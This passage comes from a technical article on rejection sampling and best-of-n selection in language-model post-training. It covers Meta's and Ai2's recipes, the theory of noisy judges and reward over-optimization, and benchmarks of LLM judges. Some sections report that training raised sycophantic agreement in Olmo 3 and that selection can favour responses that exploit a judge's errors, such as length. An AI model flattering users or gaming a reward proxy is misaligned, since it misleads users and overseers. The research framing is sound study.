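Meta kept the method for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses from the latest chat model for each prompt from human annotators, then used its own reward model to pick the best. The chat model was usually the best checkpoint from the previous round, but for some capabilities Meta used the checkpoint that was strongest at that capability. In later rounds, Meta added system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to get responses with the tone, style or format it wanted. It also adopted PagedAttention, a memory-management technique that more than doubled the number of responses it could generate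 in a given time. This speedup is the only measured benefit in the paper's description of the step, which doesn't report a measured effect on the quality of the trained model.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also supports sampling again in each round. It selected the best of 32 responses and found that drawing new candidates from the updated model was far more sample-efficient than continuing to draw from the starting checkpoint. Developers have published little else on how to arrange the rounds, and Lambert notes that they have also published little on where rejection sampling belongs in the training sequence. He and his Tülu 3 colleagues cite Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B as another frontier model developed with rejection sampling.

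### Olmo 3 and more recent models

A year after Tülu 3, Ai2 described a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Their recipe goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, without a loop in which the policy trains on its own best answers. For the SFT stage, Ai2 sampled up to 16 solutions to each of many programming problems from another model, QwQ-32B, and kept those that passed tests.

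For the preference data, they first tried to update the earlier pipeline by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the candidates. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter development model and measured its average score across nine benchmarks.

| Preference data used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Dataset from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
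| Newer judge and newer candidate models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the candidates | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-rated response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model's response over small model's, with no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 |

Upgrading the judge and the candidates together didn't improve the average. The researchers suspect that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses were nearly equal. Adding weak candidates and always rejecting the worst one gained two points.

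Although the average barely changed, some individual scores changed a lot. With the newer judge and candidates, the score on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, rose from 35.2 to 47.5. The scores on IFEval and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by about four points each.

The benefit of worse rejected responses is consistent with Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, even though they found that the quality of rejected responses matters little. The formula depends on the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is one everywhere and the model learns nothing. The Olmo 3 pipeline may have been close to this case. The same could happen in best-of-n rejection sampling if a policy's candidates are all about equally good.

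The pairs made without a judge come from delta learning. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B writes the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's response is usually better. This method needs only two responses per prompt and no judging, and it matched the improved judge pipeline. Combining both kinds of pair did better still, but about two-thirds of the lead over delta learning alone comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The final dataset for the version that answers without extended reasoning had 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus about 10,000 from longer conversations.

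For the version that reasons at length, Ettinger and colleagues also tested training only on the better response. Their development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the average to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. Using DPO instead, with the same responses as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The researchers' explanation is that the model had already trained on better examples than these. If that is right, a model with excellent SFT data may gain little from training only on the better responses, even when the judge picks them correctly.

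Doing without a judge has a drawback too, because it can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training only on the delta-learning pairs led to more such agreement than training only on the pairs that GPT had judged. Ai2's benchmark averages did not capture this difference. Both kinds of pair also favored long answers. In a fifth of the pairs of each kind, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, the Olmo 3 team therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

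Developers of reasoning models have moved rejection sampling to later in training. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes a sequence in which the developer runs reinforcement learning until it stabilizes, then samples many outputs from the resulting policy and keeps the ones that are correct and clear. The developer mixes these with other data, often for a total of about 800,000 examples, and uses the mix for a new round of SFT. According to the survey, this step broadens the model's abilities while preserving its reasoning, but the survey does not compare it with an alternative.

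The developers of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 followed the same order in 2026. Like LLM-jp, they drew four candidates per prompt, compared with 10 to 30 for Llama 3.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares the projects for which the reports give the most detail.

| Project | Who wrote the candidates | Judge | Original responses | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latest chat model, number not given | Meta's own reward models | Prompts from preference annotation came without a reference answer | Several, over five versions |
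| Llama 3 | Latest chat model, 10 to 30 per prompt | Meta's own reward model | Prompts came from human annotators | Several |
| Tülu 3, rejection-sampling trial | The policy, number not given | Not named | Mostly from people and frontier models, included among the candidates | Not given |
| Tülu 3, preference data | Four different models | GPT-4o | Not used | One |
| Olmo 3, judged preference data | A pool of models, always including weak ones | GPT-4.1 | Not used | One |

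The clearest difference between Meta and Ai2 is the judge. Meta had over a million human comparisons and updated its reward models as the policy changed. Ai2 doesn't say which judges it used for rejection sampling in Tülu 3, but it didn't have nearly as many human comparisons. For a separate comparison of PPO with DPO, it trained a reward model once and didn't try to tune it. A judge that wasn't trained on the policy's responses would probably have been worse at distinguishing between them.

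The original responses differed just as much. Llama 2 annotators wrote a prompt and compared two of the model's answers, so there was no expert answer to replace. Even where people had written SFT answers, Meta's model could often match them. In the Tülu 3 trial, a new response could enter the dataset only by replacing an existing one, which was often from GPT-4o. Each mistake by the judge therefore risked replacing a better answer with a worse one.

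The two teams were also asking different questions. For a long time, rejection sampling was the only way Meta's reward models influenced the Llama 2 policy. The alternative was to stop after SFT, which almost any useful judge could improve on. The Tülu 3 team already had a DPO stage that raised average scores by about four points, and wanted to know whether rejection sampling added enough to be worth doing. Both teams' conclusions could be right even if the method works equally well in both settings.

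The reports don't show which of these differences mattered most. Testing that would require using the same policy and prompts while varying the judge and the original responses separately. Meta kept using the method through two generations of models, which is some evidence that it was worthwhile, since generating 10 to 30 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute. But a company may keep a step because its pipeline depends on it, and Meta's researchers did not report results without it.

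## How much can choosing the best of n gain, and how much does a flawed judge lose?

The developers' reports don't separate the effect of selection from that of other changes between versions, but probability theory can estimate it. We can calculate the maximum gain by assuming a judge that always picks the best candidate, then add errors to the judge to see how much is lost. Most of this theory is about choosing an answer to show a user, not a training example, but the selection step is the same.

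### The gain from a perfect judge

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of n responses has an average quality of μ + m_n·σ, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average gain over a single response is therefore m_n·σ. The table lists this gain and three other quantities explained below.

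| n | Gain in quality | Win rate against a single response | Chance of a correct answer if 10% are correct | Divergence from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 67% | 19% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 80% | 34% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 89% | 57% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 94% | 81% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34σ | 98% | 99.9% | 3.17 |

The gain from each extra candidate shrinks quickly. The second candidate adds 0.56σ, and going from 16 candidates to 64 adds only about as much. For large n, m_n grows roughly like √(2 log n), so each further gain of that size requires multiplying the number of candidates.

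The gain also depends on σ, which measures only how much responses to the same prompt differ. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analyzed 5,000 chat prompts, each with four comparable responses from Llama models. Differences between responses to the same prompt made up only 19% of the variance in quality. The rest came from differences between prompts, which selection can't change. So σ was about 44% of the overall standard deviation, and always choosing the best of four would have gained about 0.45 of that overall standard deviation under the normal model. For a set of math problems, where each answer was either right or wrong, differences within prompts made up 70% of the variance.

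The win rate is the probability that the best of n beats one more response from the same policy. Each of the n + 1 independent responses is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the best of n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is the maximum win rate. The rate is lower if responses can tie, because a tie counts as half a win.

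If answers are either right or wrong and a share p of the policy's answers are right, at least one of n is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and a perfect judge will find it. The improvement over a single answer is largest on prompts of intermediate difficulty. With four candidates, the gain peaks at p = 37%, where selection raises accuracy to 84%. At p = 2%, selection raises accuracy only to 8%, and at p = 95%, it can add at most five points.

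### How far selection moves the policy

Training on the winners pushes the policy toward the distribution they come from. Researchers usually measure the distance between two such distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, averaged over responses from the new distribution.

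For best-of-n, the calculation is short. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that a given response beats. For ordinary responses, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For winners, it has density n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u over winners. The average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that the policy never writes the same response twice. Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. The best of n is bad with probability 1/2^n, so it is almost always good when n is large. As n grows, the divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

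If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 16 candidates and no response more probable than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005, so the formula is nearly exact for long, open-ended answers. It works badly for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where the researchers found a large error with around 20 candidates from Google's Gemma 9B model.

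Divergence matters because a policy that stays close to its starting point is more likely to keep its other abilities. Best-of-n achieves a high win rate for its divergence. Beirami and colleagues compare it with drawing responses until one reaches a fixed score. If a quarter of responses reach that score, this threshold rule takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons with a single response, while the best of four wins only 80%. But the threshold rule has a divergence of log 4, or 1.39, more than twice that of best-of-four. Best-of-ten has about the same divergence as the threshold rule and wins 91% of the time, though it needs ten draws rather than an average of four.

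### The gain from a noisy judge

A real judge's scores follow quality only loosely. The simplest model assumes that, among responses to the same prompt, quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ (the within-prompt correlation). Predicting which prompts get better answers doesn't help a judge choose the best response, because all the candidates it compares answer the same prompt.

Measure quality q and score s in standard deviations from the prompt's average. The model is then

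s = ρ·q + √(1 − ρ²)·z,

where z is random noise, independent of q. For two jointly normal variables, the expected value of q given s is ρ·s. The judge picks the candidate with the highest score, and the highest of n scores averages m_n. The winner's quality therefore averages ρ·m_n standard deviations above the mean, which makes the expected gain

ρ · m_n · σ.

A perfect judge would gain m_n·σ. Recovery is the share of this gain that the actual judge achieves, and in this model it equals ρ for any number of candidates. Landesberg derives this as a baseline for real judges, whose correlations in his tests included 0.27 and 0.70.

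With four candidates, a judge with ρ = 0.27 gains 0.28σ, compared with 0.72σ for a judge with ρ = 0.70 and 1.03σ for a perfect one. The weak judge would need about 34 candidates to gain what a perfect judge gains from two. Replacing the weak judge with the ρ = 0.70 judge multiplies the gain by 2.6, whereas going from 4 to 16 candidates multiplies it by only 1.7. A developer with a weak judge should therefore usually improve the judge before generating more candidates.

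The model also helps explain why human evaluators preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answer to a single response only 68% of the time, when a perfect judge's choice would have won 98% of the time. The model gives 68% if the correlation between the judge's scores and an individual evaluator's opinions is about 0.28. Evaluators disagree with one another, so the judge's scores may have correlated more strongly with their average opinion.

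The same calculation applies to preference pairs. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring of four candidates with the lowest-scoring one, a judge with ρ = 0.27 ranks the better response first in about 66% of pairs, so about a third of the pairs would teach the model the wrong preference. A judge with ρ = 0.70 ranks about 89% of pairs correctly. Random pairs are harder to rank, and the same two judges would get about 59% and 75% of them right.

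### When candidates tie

In the model, no two candidates get the same score, which is rarely true with an LLM judge that grades in whole numbers. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the developer has to choose at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74, which is the same as with no judge and 0.16 lower than with a perfect one.

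Partial ties reduce the gain less. If the judge ties only the first two candidates, the average is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. If it ties only the last three and puts the first above them, the ties have no effect on the gain, because ties matter only when the best candidate shares its score with a worse one.

Landesberg calculated how much would be lost with a coarse scale by reducing the number of possible scores a simulated judge could give while keeping its noise fixed.

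| Possible scores | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 57.6% |
| 100 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 54.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 5 | 40.8% |

A ten-point scale lowered this judge's recovery by 6.5 points, and a five-point scale lowered it by 17. But a finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. Landesberg asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 values. Two-thirds of the pairs of responses he compared were tied, and for almost every prompt at least two candidates shared the top score. Rounding the scores to a 20-step scale didn't change recovery. Ties probably explain much of why GPT-5's recovery was 21% rather than the 27% that its correlation predicts.

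### Over-optimization

In the normal model, more candidates always help, even with a weak judge, because m_n keeps growing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain why. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then a response that leads the average by a given number of points can expect to keep a fixed fraction of that lead in true quality,

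variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

The fraction of the winner's score lead that reflects better quality equals ρ², or about half at ρ = 0.70. On average, the winner is worse than its score implies, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

Quality can fall as n grows only if the judge's errors are different for unusual responses than for typical ones. For example, a judge might score 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly, while the remaining one is 3σ below average in quality but contains a phrase or format that makes the judge score it 5σ above average. This judge's scores have a within-prompt correlation with quality of about 0.97. With four candidates, the bad response almost never appears, and the expected gain is 1.0σ. The gain rises to 2.0σ with 64 candidates. With 256, the bad response appears for more than a fifth of prompts and is almost always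 selected when it does, which reduces the gain to 1.5σ. With 1,000, it appears for 63% of prompts, and selection leaves expected quality 0.7σ below that of a single random response.

In over-optimization, the judge's score keeps rising with n while true quality stalls or falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the judge badly overrates. Gao and colleagues suggest that answer length can produce such errors. If longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

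To measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its scores counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used these to select responses from a model of the GPT-3 generation. With d as the square root of the divergence log n − (n − 1)/n, true quality followed the curve

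R(d) = d(α − βd).

The first term is the gain before over-optimization sets in, and βd² is the growing loss from it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller β. More training data also helped, and judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

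The curve's shape suggests that a developer loses little by stopping early. If a judge's curve peaks at 1,000 candidates, then under the formula 30 candidates give 87% of the peak gain and ten give 74%. These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and current judges are much larger, so the specific values of α and β have little relevance today.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the achievable gain depends on the judge's training data. They prove that, in an idealized model, the gain can't exceed

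σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and p is the share of responses in the training data that are relevant to the current prompt. If pM is only 10, for example, the gain can't exceed 2.47σ however many candidates the policy writes. Since K grows like log n, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant training data.

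In the experiment, researchers trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then measured the largest gain each judge could achieve with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. This peak gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest judge, a formula based on log M fitted almost equally well, but those based on M or √M fitted much worse. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 at most doubles either log M or √(log M). The pattern also held when a third of the training labels were wrong. As in the earlier study, the measure of true quality came from a reward model, so neither experiment shows how human opinion would change with n.

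More candidates can also make it harder to notice that all of them are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which response is better but not whether either is acceptable. In their experiment with IMDb film reviews, the number of cases in which selection returned an unacceptable response more than doubled between n = 1 and n = 32. They propose letting annotators reject every response and training the reward model so that a score of zero marks the threshold for an acceptable one. Using this threshold as a strict filter reduced such failures by 70%. A developer building a training set could use the same threshold to drop prompts, much as LLM-jp did with its judge's helpfulness grades.

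### How bad can the loss be?

Correlation describes a judge's errors on average and can miss the rare ones that cause over-optimization. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives limits that hold even if those errors fall in the worst possible places. The paper measures the judge's error as the mean squared error, ε², over the policy's ordinary responses. It defines the loss as the difference in true quality between the selected response and what some better target policy would write.

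The limits depend on how often the original policy already writes responses like the target's. The researchers measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average of π*(y) / π(y) over responses y from the target policy,

where π* is the target policy and π the original one. If the target writes only responses from the original policy's best 1%, in their original proportions, each is 100 times as likely under the target, so C = 100. A larger C means that the policy writes good responses less often.

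Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there are cases consistent with the judge's average error in which the loss is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the judge's typical error ε is 0.1, and C = 100. The loss can then be at least ¼ · √(100 · 0.01) = 0.25. It can be this large because the judge's errors may be concentrated on the best responses. For example, a judge that is exactly right on 99% of responses and off by a full point on the other 1% also has a mean squared error of 0.01. If those are the best 1%, the judge doesn't help find them. The bound describes the worst case, and a judge whose errors are spread evenly would do much better.

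Best-of-n has its own guarantee. Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues show that once n is large enough relative to C, its loss is at most about

C · log(1/ε) / n + √(n · ε²),

for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term falls as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second term grows because selection can make any response at most n times as probable as before. The mean squared error on the winners can therefore be up to n times the error on ordinary responses. With ε = 0.1, the typical error on the winner could reach 0.2 with four candidates and 0.4 with sixteen.

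The two terms balance when n is around

( C · log(1/ε) / ε )^(2/3).

Beyond this point, the guarantee gets worse with every added candidate. For ε = 0.01 and C = 4, the formula gives about 150 candidates, but this is only a rough estimate because the formula omits constants. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like √(n · ε²), so the danger isn't just a weakness of the proof. Even with the ideal n, the loss of best-of-n can shrink more slowly than necessary as the judge improves. If ε falls to an eighth of its value, the guaranteed limit on the best-of-n loss falls only to about a quarter, while the loss of the best possible method would fall to an eighth.

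Best-of-n does better if the ratio π*(y)/π(y) is bounded for every response, not just on average. The largest value of this ratio is the constant M in von Neumann's rejection sampling. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If 10% of the policy's answers are correct and the target produces only those, each 10 times as often, the largest ratio and the average are both 10. In this situation, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method.

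### The GSM8K experiment and a more cautious rule

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per question from several small language models, then used four publicly available reward models to choose among them. On GSM8K, with the weakest reward model as the judge, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the judge's score for the selected answer kept rising.

They also tested a method designed to avoid this decline, which they call inference-time pessimism. Best-of-n always picks the top-scoring candidate, so n determines both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the judge. The pessimistic method controls reliance on the judge separately, with a parameter β. It gives each candidate a weight of

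max{ 0, (score − λ) / β },

where λ is chosen so that the weights average 1, and then uses rejection sampling to pick a response with probability proportional to its weight. Candidates that score below λ are never picked, and above λ the probability rises in proportion to the score's distance from λ.

In the sleep example, the candidates A, B, C and D scored 1.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −1.1. With β = 0.5, λ is also 0.5, and the method picks B 70% of the time and A 30%. With β = 2, the probabilities are 42% for B, 32% for A, 21% for C and 5% for D. With β = 0.2, it always picks B, as best-of-n would. The method is called pessimistic because it allows that the judge may have overrated the top candidate.

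With the right β, the loss is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which has the same form as the lower limit for any method. For a fixed β, this guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. The RSO method of Liu and colleagues also accepts some lower-scoring candidates, but its weights increase exponentially with the score. Huang and colleagues show that such weights can't always achieve the same guarantee, and that sampling exactly according to them can require exponentially many candidates when β is small.

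The table shows how much each method changed accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-n used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic method used the best β the researchers found.

| Judge | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
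| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The uncertainty is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 points for MATH, so many of the differences between the methods could be chance. The choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of method. On GSM8K, replacing the weakest judge with the strongest changed the best-of-n result by almost 19 points, while the pessimistic method's largest advantage, which came with the weakest judge, was 6.5 points. The comparison favors the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a value where over-optimization was likely. A developer using best-of-n could avoid much of the decline by drawing fewer candidates. After seeing the results, the researchers suggested that the differences were often too small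 to detect because these tasks have right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-n will do well on such tasks.

### From answer-time selection to training data

These experiments measure the quality of selected responses before any training on them. The results apply directly to the quality of a training set, because the selected responses are the same whether a developer shows them to users or trains on them. Under the normal model, responses chosen from four candidates by a judge with ρ = 0.27 will be about 0.28σ better on average than random responses, but worse than the dataset's original responses if those beat random responses by more than that. The experiments don't show how much of this improvement a trained model would keep. Landesberg says that he ran no training and that his results apply to it only by analogy.

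Some of a judge's errors should matter less in training than at answer time. If the judge picks the wrong winner for reasons that vary from prompt to prompt, the mistakes have no consistent pattern for the model to learn, so they mostly just reduce the improvement. But a consistent bias, such as favoring long answers, appears throughout the dataset, and the model can learn it as easily as any real improvement.

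Over-optimization often appears only with hundreds or thousands of candidates, but developers who draw only 4 to 30 can still encounter it if they repeat the loop, which has the same effect as drawing more candidates. If training worked perfectly, the model after one round would write responses exactly like its previous best-of-n winners, and choosing the best of n from this new model would be the same as choosing the best of n² from the original one. Two rounds with 16 candidates would equal a single choice among 256, and four rounds with ten would equal a choice among 10,000. Real training reproduces the winners less exactly, so the effect is weaker, but several rounds with the same judge can still reach the range where its rare errors start to determine which response is chosen.

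Over-optimization also occurs when developers train directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. With d again as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the trained models' win rates followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Win rates rose at first and then fell as training moved the model further away, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and a correction for length in the training objective didn't prevent the decline.

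A developer can reduce the problem by retraining the judge on responses from the latest policy, as Meta did with its weekly comparisons for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimated that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add a gain of β·d·log k. They assumed that α and β stay the same from stage to stage but did not test this. Retraining reduces only the loss that comes from the policy moving away from the responses the judge was trained on. Ordinary noise in the scores, whose effect is part of α, remains, so a judge that can't distinguish good candidates from slightly better ones will have the same difficulty in every round.

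## How well do available judges pick the best candidate?

In the normal model, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, so a developer who knew that correlation could estimate a judge's value before generating any training data. Published evaluations of judges usually report a different measure, such as how closely a judge's scores match reference scores across a whole dataset. Landesberg measured agreement both within prompts and across the dataset on the same responses, and found that the dataset-wide figure can look good even when the judge picks only slightly better than chance.

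### Agreement across prompts and within them

The test used the 5,000 chat prompts from the last section, which came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Of the four responses to each prompt, two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. A reference label between 0 and 1 stood for each response's true quality. The judge scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring response won, with ties broken at random.

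The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels across all responses and 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% expected from random choice, and its recovery was 21.0%.

The global correlation is higher because it also gives the judge credit for knowing which prompts tend to get good answers. It splits into two parts,

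r_global = √(B_s · B_q) · r_between + √(W_s · W_q) · r_within,

where B_s and B_q are the shares of the variance in scores and labels that lie between prompts, and W_s and W_q are the shares within them. Landesberg found that 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels lay between prompts. The formula then becomes 0.47 = 0.77 · r_between + 0.22 · 0.27, and the second term contributes only 0.06. A judge with the same knowledge of prompts but no idea which response was better would still have a global correlation of 0.41. One that ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly would reach only 0.63.

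Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help it pick the best candidate. A formula that keeps the scores in the same order can make them match the labels better, but the top candidate stays the same. When Landesberg fitted such a formula for five judges, their global correlations rose by 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. The dataset had a fifth response to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including these responses raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. It ranked the unhelpful response below a normal one in 98% of the pairs it didn't tie. A developer who tests a judge on a mix of responses from strong and weak models could get similarly inflated results, then find that the judge performs far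 worse on candidates from a single policy.

### The source of the labels

All these figures depend on labels that Landesberg took from an earlier evaluation project, and he doesn't state who or what assigned them. A remark in an appendix implies that humans did, but the labels more probably came from GPT-5. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five Llama configurations, including the unhelpful one. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled these scores to 0–1 and treated them as the truth. The judge they tested was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that cost about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

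This also raises a doubt about which judge had a recovery of 21.0%. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0, but Landesberg and Narayan report that GPT-5 didn't offer that setting and that they ran GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, Landesberg measured correlations for GPT-4.1-nano of 0.49 globally and 0.29 within prompts, almost the same as the main judge's, although its recovery there was only 2%. When he ran GPT-5 on 40 prompts, its recovery was 79.8%. Most likely, the main results compare GPT-4.1-nano's scores with GPT-5's labels. In that case, the 21.0% and the coarse, often tied scores described earlier belong to a cheap judge and are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 judges.

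If GPT-5 did write the labels, its recovery of 79.8% partly measures how consistent its judgments are, and closely related models have an advantage too. Judges can also favor responses that they or related models wrote. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini assess programs it had written, and it overrated them by an average of 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. When all the candidates come from one policy, this bias may raise all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. It would matter more if the policy's candidates were compared with an original response from another source.

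Noise in the labels, by contrast, makes judges look worse. GPT-5 scored each response only once, at temperature 1.0, so some responses got a high label by luck. Choosing the response with the highest label therefore appears to gain more than a perfect judge could, and a real judge recovers a smaller share of that inflated gain.

Math problems avoid both difficulties because each answer is either right or wrong. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%, so questionable labels are not the only cause of weak selection.

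### Comparing the prediction with five judges

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts. The third column gives the within-prompt correlation, which is also the recovery the normal model predicts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 59.7% |
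| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% | 60.7% |

The prediction is off by at most six points, for Claude Sonnet 4, which is within the uncertainty of about seven points either way that comes from measuring each recovery figure on only 500 prompts. It holds even for judges that tied more than half of all pairs, probably because ties lower the measured correlation as well as recovery. So a developer can use the within-prompt correlation to estimate recovery on chat prompts like these.

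The estimate is less reliable for other kinds of data. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge has to find a good response among several bad ones, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On 300 pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.62, but recovery was 49.5%. The formula only holds for normally distributed labels, and labels like these aren't normally distributed.

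GPT-5.2's lead is hard to interpret if GPT-5 wrote the labels. Llama 3.3 70B's result is more informative for a developer who wants an open judge. It was the only one of the five judges with publicly available weights, and it had the lowest recovery. It also wrote three of the four responses to each prompt, so the test was much like having a policy judge its own candidates.

### Candidates from a single model

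In best-of-n training, one policy usually writes all the new candidates. Landesberg's closest test to this setup used 24 prompts, with four responses to each from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses, and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The global correlation was 0.70, higher than in the main test, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was only 2.2%. The judge picked the best response for 27.4% of prompts, barely more than chance.

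The result is alarming but very imprecise, because it comes from only 24 prompts. The main test used 5,000 prompts and had a margin of error of about two points. If responses vary about as much here, the margin with 24 prompts is around 30 points either way, so a recovery of 2.2% is compatible with both the 29% that the correlation predicts and a judge that does harm.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested selection from a single model on a much larger scale in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers eight datasets in math, programming and instruction following. Eight models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters wrote the responses, though not every model was used in every subject. For each prompt, a model wrote one response by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and nine more by sampling at temperature 1.0. Ten open models with 7 to 70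 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for judging by their developers, then chose among the ten responses.

The greedy response was usually better than a sampled one, so Zhou and colleagues used it as the baseline. They define a judge's helpfulness as

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy),

where p_judge is the average performance of the judge's choices, p_greedy that of the greedy responses, and p_oracle that of perfect choices. If the greedy responses solve 60% of problems, the judge's choices 64% and perfect choices 80%, helpfulness is 0.2. A negative value means that the developer would have done better to keep the greedy response and skip the judge.

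Recovery has the same form but uses random choice as its baseline. Random choice had an average helpfulness of −0.193, which allows a rough conversion between the two measures. The table gives both for each judge, using the judging method that worked best for it.

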